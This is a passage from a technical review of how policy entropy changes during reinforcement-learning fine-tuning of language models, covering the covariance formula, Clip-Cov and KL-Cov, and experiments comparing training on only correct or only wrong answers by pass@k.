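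$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}(\log \pi_v,\ \pi_v A_v).$$

The natural policy gradient removes the factor $\pi_v$ from the logit change, which leaves the simpler form

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}(\log \pi_v,\ A_v).$$

To first order, the entropy change is then minus the step size times the covariance of log-probability and advantage. Language model training rarely uses the natural gradient because it requires a lot of computation, but Cui and colleagues base their interventions on this second form.

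If only the most likely of the three tokens in the earlier example, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, leads to a correct answer, the advantages are 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. Entropy then falls by 0.081 per unit of step size under the ordinary gradient and by 0.232 under the natural gradient. If the most likely token is instead the only one that leads to a wrong answer, entropy rises by the same amounts.

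The two forms can give opposite signs for the change in entropy. If the three tokens lead to a correct answer 50%, 0% and 100% of the time, the ordinary gradient lowers entropy by 0.017 per unit of step size, while the natural gradient raises it by 0.024. Tokens that score highly on the simpler covariance therefore do not always lower entropy in practice.

Both results assume that each token after each prefix has its own freely adjustable logit (a tabular softmax policy). They also assume that the update is a small, plain gradient step, averaged exactly over the current policy's samples, with no clipping. The derivation leaves out how an update changes which prefixes the model reaches, and therefore which positions enter the average.

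Other derivations relax the assumption of free logits. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with gradients of the model's parameters, but to get a simple expression it assumes that the gradients of different tokens' log-probabilities are at right angles and that their squared length is constant. The first assumption fails even for free logits. In the example, the gradients for the two most likely tokens have an inner product of −0.44 rather than 0. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) drops the tabular assumption but derives only bounds on the entropy change.

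### Why the covariance is usually positive

The covariance is positive when the answers a model favours tend to be correct. Cui and colleagues attribute this to calibration, meaning that a pretrained model's confidence is a fair guide to whether it is right. Jin and colleagues provide separate support with their finding that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. After GRPO, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller, which would make the covariance shrink as training goes on.

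In a well-calibrated model, rewards go mostly to likely tokens, because the model samples them often and they tend to lead to correct answers. Penalties fall more heavily on less likely tokens. Both kinds of update lower entropy, as the four combinations of sign and probability imply.

Training on rewards alone and training on penalties alone have the same expected gradient, so the formula does not distinguish between them. The covariance account can therefore explain why entropy falls under ordinary training, but not why Zhu and colleagues found that positive-only training narrows a model more than negative-only training does.

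### Comparing the covariance with measured entropy

Cui and colleagues checked the formula on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with fresh answers and no clipping. They treated each whole response as a single action and computed the covariance within each prompt's group of responses, using the average log-probability per token. The covariance stayed positive throughout, but it was largest early on, when entropy fell fastest, and then settled at a lower level. It was also higher on prompts the model usually solved than on hard ones, as expected if confidence is a poorer guide to correctness on hard problems.

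The paper's abstract calls the match exact, but the body shows only that two curves have similar shapes. Two quantities that both start high and then decline will have similar curves whether or not one drives the other. A stricter test would check whether the covariance at a given step predicts the entropy change at that step.

Jin and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five settings: GRPO with one update per batch, GRPO with four, two runs each restricted to one sign of advantage, and a run that reweighted positive advantages. They recorded both forms of the covariance and computed rank correlations with the fall in entropy. The correlations were generally weak. Jin and colleagues suggest that the optimiser explains this, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps while their runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam. With Adam's rescaling, the logit changes are no longer proportional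 to $\pi_v A_v$.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not repeat the runs with plain gradient steps. Cui and colleagues' figures for individual tokens suggest another possible cause. For every token in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, they calculated how far its log-probability and its advantage were above their batch averages, then multiplied the two differences to get a score. The covariance is the average of these scores. The last column of the table multiplies each group's mean score by its share of tokens.

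| Tokens, ranked by score | Mean score | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 | 0.006 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 | 0.028 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 | 0.070 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| All | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The top half of tokens contributes 0.076 and the bottom half about −0.073. These large contributions nearly cancel, leaving a small covariance that the choice of prompts and answers in a batch could easily outweigh. Entropy can tend to fall over the long run even when correlations from one step to the next are very weak.

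Tests closer to individual tokens have been more favourable, such as Hao and colleagues' comparison of predicted and measured changes at single positions. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that adding up single-token predictions gives the right overall trend.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, used a formula based on one from Hao and colleagues to predict entropy changes during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The sum of the predicted changes was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, while entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero. The sum then approached zero as entropy levelled off. Entropy followed almost the same path in a variant with only one update per batch. Clipping never acts in that variant, so the collapse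 does not require it. Clipping can still contribute, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue from theory and experiments in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*.

### Entropy and accuracy across eleven models

Cui and colleagues also studied how entropy and accuracy change together in ordinary training, with no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from the base model. They trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. Over 2,400 gradient steps, on average 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%.

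They fitted the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ with

$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. The curve implies a ceiling of $b - a$, which a model reaches when its entropy is zero. For the Qwen2.5 family, they fitted the two coefficients on the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The average root-mean-square error was 0.9% for mathematics and 1.2% for code, and for the final step alone it was 0.5% and 1.9%. Three training algorithms applied to Qwen2.5-7B gave essentially the same curve. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size.

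These small errors provide only limited support for the exponential form, because the curve is close to a straight line between 0.5 and 0 nats. A fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.25 nats raises the predicted accuracy by $0.36a$, and a fall from 0.25 to 0 raises it by $0.28a$. Many other formulas would therefore fit about as well. The function also takes entropy as its input, so predicting accuracy at a later step requires either knowing the entropy at that step or assuming it will be close to zero.

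Cui and colleagues doubt that the relation is universal, because studies with other models or with older answers found different entropy patterns. They think models reach the ceiling because they use up their entropy, not because reinforcement learning is inherently limited. They therefore expect that training that preserved entropy could exceed the ceiling.

Jin and colleagues tested whether a model has to lose entropy to become more accurate. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an entropy of 0.366 nats, measured on its responses to 1,000 prompts. They then trained the model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy was below that value and grew stronger for as long as entropy stayed below it. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus.

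Over five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 20.4% for the base model to 45.4% with the adaptive bonus, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. Entropy was 0.309 nats in the run with the bonus and 0.018 in the ordinary run. The lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much for a single run, and on the two benchmarks outside mathematics the run with the bonus did worse (18.0% against 21.1%). But the model gained about 25 points on mathematics while keeping most of its entropy, so higher accuracy does not require losing entropy. The fitted curve can still hold for runs that do nothing to preserve entropy, like those it was fitted to.

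Keeping entropy up does not guarantee higher accuracy either. Cui and colleagues tested a fixed entropy bonus and found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve on the other runs. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared several training methods at 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that their accuracy rankings did not follow their entropy rankings. One GRPO variant, GTPO, lost almost all its entropy early but scored 61% and 71% on MATH500 at the two sizes.

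### Restraining the tokens with the highest covariance

If a few tokens account for most of the covariance, limiting their updates should preserve entropy. Cui and colleagues tested this with two methods that use the token scores in the table above. Clip-Cov drops the gradients of 0.02% of the tokens in a batch, chosen at random from those with scores between 1 and 5. KL-Cov penalises changes in the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens, which are the top 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

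Such small fractions could matter because the top 0.2% of tokens in the table contributes 0.006 to the average score, twice the overall average of 0.003. On this measure, cancelling their updates entirely would turn the expected fall in entropy into a rise.

Both methods kept entropy higher, and stronger interventions raised it further. After entropy under GRPO levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks also improved, from 38.6% with GRPO to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.8% to 50.3% and 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. Both methods also beat Clip-Higher, which loosens the upper clip limit, at both model sizes.

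This is stronger evidence than the matching curves because it comes from changing the supposed cause and observing the effect, but it doesn't show which tokens are responsible. A token scores highly if it is likely and gets a reward, or if it is unlikely and gets a penalty. The highest scores almost certainly belong to the penalised tokens. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, and the batch average is roughly minus the policy entropy, so a rewarded token's log-probability can exceed the average by no more than the entropy. In groups of eight answers, the advantage is at most 2.65. With the starting entropy of 0.37 nats that Jin and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a rewarded token could score at most about 0.97, just below Clip-Cov's threshold.

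Qwen2.5-7B may have started with higher entropy, but its entropy would have to exceed 2.1 nats for rewarded tokens to reach 5.65, the mean score in the top 0.02%. Clip-Cov therefore probably preserves entropy largely by cancelling penalties on unlikely tokens in wrong answers. This agrees with the covariance formula but does not support the common summary that rewards on likely tokens cause the collapse.

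KL-Cov also differs from GRPO in that its loss and pseudocode omit GRPO's usual clipping for every token. Jin and colleagues found that removing clipping alone raised entropy from 0.018 to 0.067, well below the entropy they recorded with KL-Cov, so removing clipping can account for only part of KL-Cov's effect.

Jin and colleagues repeated both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added a control that dropped the gradients of randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages. The control dropped the same proportion of tokens as Clip-Cov. Accuracy and pass@64 in the table are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

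| Training method | Entropy (nats) | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Random positive tokens dropped | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |

Clip-Cov preserved far more entropy than the random control, so choosing tokens by covariance does affect entropy. The gains in this experiment were in pass@64, where Clip-Cov led by 4.5 points, but neither covariance method improved average accuracy over GRPO. The two studies used different base models, response lengths and numbers of updates per batch, and any of these differences might explain why the accuracy gain did not reappear.

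Results elsewhere are also mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training a model to act as an agent, reports that with Clip-Cov entropy fell only slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64, after other remedies had failed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, KL-Cov had the highest average accuracy at 7 billion parameters, but the Clip-Cov run at that size fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH500 within 400 steps, as responses reached the length limit without giving a final answer. Almost all answers were then wrong, so most updates had neither a reward signal nor any tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

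### An added term for unequal rewards and penalties

*Don't Let Gains FADE* extends the covariance formula to training in which rewards and penalties have different total weights. Let $m_S$ be the total weight on correct answers and $m_F$ the total weight on wrong ones, so that the average advantage is $m_S - m_F$. The paper's formula is

$$\Delta H \approx \eta\big[(m_S - m_F)\,H - \mathrm{Cov}(A, \log \pi)\big].$$

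The first term, which the paper calls entropy drift, disappears when the two weights are equal, as in GRPO. If the formula were right, the balance of rewards and penalties would affect entropy even with exact gradients.

Adding a constant to every advantage shows that the drift term cannot be right. The exact first-order change is

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\; \mathbb{E}[\log \pi\, \nabla \log \pi]^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}[A\, \nabla \log \pi].$$

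Adding a constant $c$ to $A$ changes neither the second average nor the entropy change, because the constant acts as a baseline. The paper then replaces this product with $\mathbb{E}[A \log \pi]$, under what it calls a local projection assumption. After the replacement, adding $c$ raises the predicted entropy change by $\eta c H$, so the drift term comes from the replacement.

The paper argues that the replacement is exact for the natural gradient, but only the covariance remains in that case too. The natural gradient changes each logit in proportion to its advantage, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

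The error can reverse the predicted direction of entropy change. Suppose that only the likeliest of the three example tokens leads to a correct answer, and that training gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0. The formula with drift predicts that entropy rises by 0.31 per unit of step size, whereas under the natural gradient it falls by 0.23. Because log-probabilities are never positive, the formula predicts that positive-only training can never lower entropy. Yet positive-only training did lower entropy in single-sign experiments, including Jin and colleagues'. The paper's text also says that an excess of reward speeds up the collapse, although a positive drift term in its equation slows it down.

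In the paper's experiments with many weighting schemes, entropy closely followed the ratio of positive to negative weight, and more weight on penalties kept entropy higher. Exact gradients would have a different effect. Suppose we double the penalties in a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, on a prompt the model solves 30% of the time. The expected gradient keeps its direction but becomes 1.3 times as large, so entropy should fall faster if the covariance is positive. The observed effect must therefore come from the sampling, the reuse of older answers, clipping or the optimiser. The paper's training system generated answers on separate machines while the model was being updated, so some answers were likely slightly outdated.

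### From free logits to shared weights

Only one of the two steps in the original derivation carries over fully to a transformer. The relation between entropy and logit changes follows from ordinary calculus and holds at any given position in any softmax model if the changes are small. The formula for the logit changes holds only if each logit can change independently, but updates in a transformer interfere with one another through the shared weights.

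*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* acknowledges that there is no rigorous theory of this interference yet. It argues that the sum of the single-token effects still dominates at the small learning rates used in fine-tuning, and it cites its own measured trends as support. Measuring the actual logit changes would help find the cause of Jin and colleagues' weak correlations. If the covariance with measured logit changes predicted entropy well but the covariance with advantages did not, the cause would be the optimiser or the shared weights.

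Experiments show interference between prompts. For example, Song and colleagues found that the loss of variety spreads to unsolved questions. Jin and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about the text of prompts and found that training on mathematics lowered it for mathematics prompts and, to a lesser extent, for instruction-following prompts that were not part of the training.

A correct prediction of the entropy change may also provide little information about reasoning. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) proves that if the vocabulary is divided into two classes of tokens, the covariance splits exactly into changes within each class and a shift of probability between them. A fall in total entropy may therefore come from changes in wording alone.

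The formula also describes only one step at a time. Given the covariance, it predicts the direction of the next change in entropy, but not how the covariance will change over thousands of steps. A positive covariance is an empirical fact about models whose most probable answers are usually right. On problems where a model's most probable answer is usually wrong, the formula predicts that entropy will rise at first.

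## Training on only correct or only wrong answers

The covariance formula gives the same prediction for positive-only and negative-only training, so only experiments can show whether they differ in practice. In most experiments on positive-only training, accuracy on mathematics rises quickly and entropy collapses. The effects of negative-only training depend more on the model, the weighting and the task.

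### Correct answers alone

Training a model on its own correct answers is an old and simple method. One version, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), samples several answers per prompt, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest, much as if a person had written them. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined how much GRPO gains over RAFT by also using the wrong answers.

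RAFT++ is RAFT with two additions from PPO, a correction for answers from an older policy and a clip limit. The clip limit mattered, because RAFT with the correction alone did worse than plain RAFT.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a smaller general model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts with four answers per prompt. They tuned each method separately. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged across three mathematics benchmarks with 16 answers per problem.

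| Method | Answers used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | correct only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | correct only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | both, weighted +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | both | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | both | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models. On Qwen, it learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. Its entropy dropped much faster than GRPO's on both models, and its progress slowed once entropy had settled at a low level.

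Xiong and colleagues conclude that a low-entropy policy rarely produces new lines of reasoning, which leaves training with less to learn from. They tested this by raising the upper clip limit for RAFT++ on Llama from 0.2 to 0.28. Entropy stabilised, and the model did better late in training than it had with the lower limit. This supports their explanation, although the higher limit also lets unlikely tokens in correct answers gain more probability per batch, which could help for reasons other than entropy.

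RAFT++ differs from GRPO in two ways besides lacking penalties. It gives every correct answer the same weight, whereas GRPO gives more weight to rare successes, and it keeps updating on prompts that the model has already solved. Either difference could speed up the fall in entropy. The study measured average accuracy rather than pass@k, so entropy is its only evidence of lost variety.

### Prompts with no correct answer

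Plain REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ on Llama, even though it also trained on wrong answers. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues changed one part of REINFORCE at a time, on Llama only. Dropping prompts whose four answers were all wrong raised training reward the most, while dropping prompts whose answers were all correct had little effect. Dropping both kinds kept entropy more stable, and the resulting method, Reinforce-Rej, matched GRPO, scoring 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama.

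Prompts with only wrong answers were probably very common. Llama answered 13.1% of the benchmark questions correctly before training. If every problem had that success rate, all four answers would be wrong 57% of the time, and the share would be larger if difficulty varied around the same average. If the training problems were about as hard as the benchmark questions, most prompts would at first have produced only penalties.

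When every answer in a group is wrong, the group gives no information about which answers are better. Penalising them all equally has the same effect as shifting the baseline. It adds only noise if the current model generated the answers, but pushes the model away from answers generated by an earlier version. Equal rewards pull the model back towards those older answers, which may be why removing prompts with only correct answers made less difference than removing prompts with only wrong ones.

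Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it skips prompts with only wrong answers. One of their variants casts doubt on this. It also skips those prompts, because it subtracts the group's mean reward, but it did not improve the reward and it moved the model further from its starting point.

By their definitions, GRPO differs from that variant only in dividing by the standard deviation, and this step added little when they applied it to Reinforce-Rej. These results are hard to reconcile, unless the variants also averaged the loss over a batch differently. The finding that removing all-wrong prompts helps REINFORCE is therefore better supported than the explanation of GRPO's advantage.

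Zhu and colleagues kept prompts with only wrong answers at full weight in their negative-only training and still got good results. Their model was much better at solving its training problems than the model in the other study. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B found a correct answer within eight attempts on 88.4% of the MATH test problems, so only about one prompt in nine would have had eight wrong answers. Penalties may do more harm when a model rarely succeeds, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

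### Rewards and penalties compared by pass@k

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight answers per prompt. The positive-only run used only the correct answers, each weighted +1, and the negative-only run used only the wrong ones, each weighted −1. They then sampled 256 answers per test problem at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent.

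| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

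The most surprising result is that negative-only training, which never rewards a correct answer, raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as PPO and GRPO did.

Positive-only training also improved pass@1 but fell behind the base model with more attempts. On MATH it was already behind at k = 4 (81.6% against 83.7%), and at k = 256 it left 8.8% of problems unsolved, nearly three times the base model's 3.1%. GRPO also fell behind the base model, but by a smaller margin and only from k = 16.

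Negative-only training never scored below the base model on MATH, but its lead shrank from 12.5 points at k = 1 to 1.7 at k = 8 and zero at k = 128. On this benchmark, it preserved the range of problems the base model could solve but did not extend it.

Entropy on held-out problems followed the same order. It dropped quickly under positive-only training, declined gradually under PPO and GRPO, and stayed close to the base model's level under negative-only training. It recovered slightly late in the PPO run. Accuracy on the model's single most likely answer rose fastest under positive-only training, but then levelled off, and the other methods overtook it. RAFT++ had slowed similarly.

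### How large the differences are

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% for negative-only training and 46.7% for the base model is a difference of two problems, 16 against 14. The base model's score also fell from 46.7% at k = 256 to 36.6% at k = 128, which is possible only if at least five of its 14 solved problems had three or fewer correct answers among the 256. Another set of samples could easily have included no correct answer to some of those problems.

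The advantage over the base model is more reliable at smaller k. At k = 64, negative-only training reached 40.2% and the base model 30.8%, and each estimate averages over all the ways of choosing 64 answers from 256. However, this averaging does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems.

AIME 2025 also provides almost no evidence that positive-only training reduces coverage. The positive-only model scored within 0.8 points of the base model from k = 16 to k = 128 and was one problem behind at k = 256. The clear losses are on MATH and AMC23. On AMC23, the gap at k = 256 is three of the 40 problems, but it was already 4.8 points at k = 16 and widened as k increased. The standard MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so the 5.7-point loss there is about 285 problems and is the strongest single result in the study.

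MATH has enough problems to show a loss, but the model may have partly memorised it. Jin and colleagues warn that Qwen2.5 models may have seen older benchmarks during their original training, so they chose AIME 2025, which took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math, for model selection. AIME 2025 is the benchmark least likely to have been memorised, but it is small and shows almost no loss. Memorisation alone would not explain why one kind of training lost more than the other, but it limits how far the MATH result extends to unfamiliar problems.

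### Differences in the training set-up

Zhu and colleagues used a small KL penalty, which penalises drift from the base model, in the PPO and GRPO runs. They left it out of the positive-only and negative-only runs because they found that those methods worked better without it. PPO and GRPO might also have scored higher without it, so the claim that negative-only training matches or beats them is less secure than the comparison between positive-only and negative-only training.

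The penalty probably doesn't explain why PPO and GRPO lost entropy, because it keeps a model close to its starting distribution. The small entropy bonus cannot explain the differences between the four runs, because it was the same in all of them.

The runs that trained on only correct or only wrong answers also used fewer answers per batch than PPO and GRPO. As accuracy rises, the model makes fewer mistakes to train on, so training on only wrong answers might preserve variety simply because it changes the model less.

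The MATH scores are evidence against this as the full explanation. If both methods moved along the same path, with accuracy rising and variety falling, the one that had moved less would have the lower pass@1. But negative-only training scored higher than positive-only training at both pass@1 (75.7% against 74.1%) and pass@256 (96.9% against 91.2%). The evidence is weaker on AIME 2025 and AMC23, where positive-only training led slightly at pass@1.

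The evaluation temperature of 0.6 may also have disadvantaged the low-entropy models at large k. Testing at several temperatures would show how much of the loss a higher temperature could recover. Jin and colleagues evaluated at a temperature of 1.0 and also found lower coverage after positive-only training than after negative-only training, so the lower temperature cannot account for the whole difference.

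Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models. They report that performance declined when negative-only training ran for hundreds of gradient steps, and they propose a method, Weighted-REINFORCE, that keeps a reduced weight on correct answers.

### Recovering an ability that the model already has

Zhu and colleagues' second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which in thinking mode reasons at length before answering. They trained and tested it in non-thinking mode, where the prompt contains an empty reasoning block and the model normally goes straight to its solution. They wanted to see which methods could bring out abilities it already shows in thinking mode.

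In thinking mode, the untrained model had a pass@1 of 94.5% and a pass@64 of 97.8% on MATH. Negative-only training in non-thinking mode reached 94.0% and 98.0%, and GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Positive-only training brought no improvement and substantially lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

Zhu and colleagues infer that rewards strengthen the model's dominant behaviour and suppress stronger abilities that it shows less often. Penalties weaken the dominant behaviour when it fails, so an alternative can become more likely. This agrees with their analysis of single updates.

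Positive-only training may instead have failed because it discouraged long reasoning, regardless of its effect on variety. The loss divides by answer length, which gives positive-only training a relative preference for short answers. Thinking mode depends on long answers, and the training set-up allowed up to 32,768 tokens. Repeating the run without the division would help distinguish between the two explanations.

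Qwen3-4B had learned to reason at length before this training began. The result therefore shows that penalties can restore a behaviour the model already has in another mode, but not that they would produce that behaviour in a model without it.

### The same comparison with GRPO's advantages

Jin and colleagues removed several of these differences by using GRPO for both runs, training one only on tokens with advantages of at least zero and the other only on tokens with advantages of at most zero. Tokens with an advantage of exactly zero contribute no gradient, so the runs amount to positive-only and negative-only training.

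Each run trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 256 prompts per batch, 16 answers per prompt and four updates per batch. No run used a KL penalty, and every token in a group of answers had equal weight regardless of the length of its answer. The table gives entropy in nats and the other results in percent. The mathematics columns average five benchmarks, and the last two columns average a coding benchmark and a test of instruction following.

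| Training | Entropy | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 55.3 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| Positive-only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 19.6 | 52.5 |
| Negative-only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 18.7 | 44.3 |

Positive-only training ended with the lowest entropy of all the methods compared. GRPO's advantages are zero when all 16 answers to a prompt are correct, so this run made no updates on those prompts. Entropy can therefore collapse without continued training on solved prompts, and without a loss that divides by answer length.

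GRPO's advantages do introduce one new difference between the runs. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt and $P_c$ the total probability of correct answers, as before. In large groups, positive-only and negative-only training then follow, respectively,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\;\nabla P_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\nabla P_c.$$

For any one prompt, the exact gradient has the same direction in both methods, but positive-only training gives more weight to hard prompts and negative-only training gives more weight to easy ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between log-probability and advantage was larger on prompts that the model usually solved. With exact gradients, negative-only training should therefore lower entropy more than positive-only training. In the runs, positive-only training lowered it more, so the difference must come from the causes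 that the exact-gradient argument leaves out.

The negative-only run more than doubled entropy, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that negative-only training preserved it. The weighting of wrong answers may explain the difference. GRPO gives a single wrong answer among 16 an advantage of −3.9, while Zhu and colleagues used −1 for every mistake. The training problems and the entropy bonus also differed.

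GRPO, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, ended with an entropy of 0.018 nats, only slightly above the 0.015 nats from positive-only training. Penalties can therefore greatly increase entropy on their own but do very little to prevent its collapse when combined with rewards at GRPO's usual weights.

### What high entropy did and did not preserve

On mathematics, the pass@64 results of Jin and colleagues agree with the earlier ones. On MATH500, a subset of the MATH test problems, the base model solved 95.6% of problems within 64 attempts, compared with 91.0% after positive-only training and 96.0% after negative-only training. Averaged over the five benchmarks, positive-only training scored less than a percentage point below the base model, partly because it solved three more problems on AIME 2025. The average is therefore weak evidence that positive-only training generally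 reduces coverage relative to the base model, but it shows a clear gap between the two kinds of training.

Another of the paper's runs achieved good coverage with low entropy. GRPO with one update per batch ended at 0.118 nats, less than a seventh of the entropy of negative-only training. Its pass@64 of 74.4% and average accuracy of 44.1% were both slightly higher than those of negative-only training.

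Outside mathematics, negative-only training did poorly despite its high entropy. On the coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it left average accuracy unchanged at 3.6%, while positive-only training raised it to 10.9%. Pass@64 fell from 30.2% to 26.5% under negative-only training and rose to 33.5% under positive-only training.

The pattern was different for instruction following, where negative-only training raised accuracy from 22.7% to 33.7%, the highest of any method in the study, but lowered pass@64 from 80.5% to 62.1%.

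Presumably the model came to follow some instructions reliably and others almost never. This can evidently happen even when the model's average uncertainty about the next token is high.

Negative-only training may not raise entropy in every model either. When Jin and colleagues repeated it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average probability of both correct and wrong responses increased, although they had expected the penalties to lower it. This suggests that the penalties made Llama more certain on those problems. Penalties on unlikely tokens could have this effect.

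### Open-ended questions

In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on medical questions that have no single correct answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on two Chinese datasets, RJUA (urology) and CMD (five medical departments).

Their reward combined a format check, word overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE-L), a relevance score from a separate reranker model, and a language model's rating of the reasoning. For each group of four answers to a prompt, they treated answers at or above the group's mean reward as positive and those below it as negative. A "negative" answer may therefore still be a good one.

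Much as in mathematics, entropy dropped rapidly under positive-only training and stayed higher under negative-only training. Answers became shorter with positive-only training and longer with negative-only training. All the runs used the same KL penalty, which removed that difference between the methods.

In the mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, positive-only training improved fastest at first. On the medical questions, however, reward rose only a little with positive-only training and faster with negative-only training. Zeng and colleagues suggest that penalties steer the model away from poor answers more quickly when the range of possible answers is very large.

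The final scores depend on the measure. In the table, "best of 8" is the highest score among eight answers to the same question, so it is the closest equivalent to pass@k. The judge column gives a language model's rating of quality.

| Model and dataset | Training | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L, best of 8 | Relevance | Relevance, best of 8 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RJUA | Positive-only | 0.293 | 0.327 | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.738 |
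| Qwen3-8B, RJUA | Negative-only | 0.327 | 0.361 | 0.971 | 0.990 | 0.702 |
| Qwen3-8B, CMD | Positive-only | 0.147 | 0.173 | 0.688 | 0.821 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-8B, CMD | Negative-only | 0.194 | 0.220 | 0.792 | 0.879 | 0.544 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RJUA | Positive-only | 0.287 | 0.294 | 0.944 | 0.970 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RJUA | Negative-only | 0.246 | 0.359 | 0.858 | 0.994 | – |

For Qwen3-8B, negative-only training scored higher than positive-only training on word overlap and relevance, but the judge preferred the answers from positive-only training, by a wide margin on CMD. The faster rise in reward is therefore not clear evidence of better medical answers.

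The overlap and relevance scores measure closeness to a reference answer, so a model could score well by giving the same good answer every time. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless take the higher scores as signs of diversity. The gain from taking the best of eight answers is a better indicator of variety. Under both kinds of training, this gain in ROUGE-L was 0.034 on RJUA and 0.026 on CMD, so negative-only training's lead was no larger with eight answers than with one.

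The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was closer to the one in mathematics. Negative-only training scored lower on ROUGE-L than positive-only training with one answer (0.246 against 0.287) but higher with eight (0.359 against 0.294). Going from one answer to eight raised the score by 0.113 after negative-only training and by only 0.007 after positive-only training, so here the negative-only model's answers did vary much more in quality.

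## When penalising wrong answers damages the model

Negative-only training did well in short runs on mathematics, but performance declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues continued it for hundreds of gradient steps. They conclude that penalties may not protect a model's existing knowledge over the long term, and suggest using negative-only training as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning. Performance did not decline in this way with Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives each correct answer a tenth of the weight of each wrong one.

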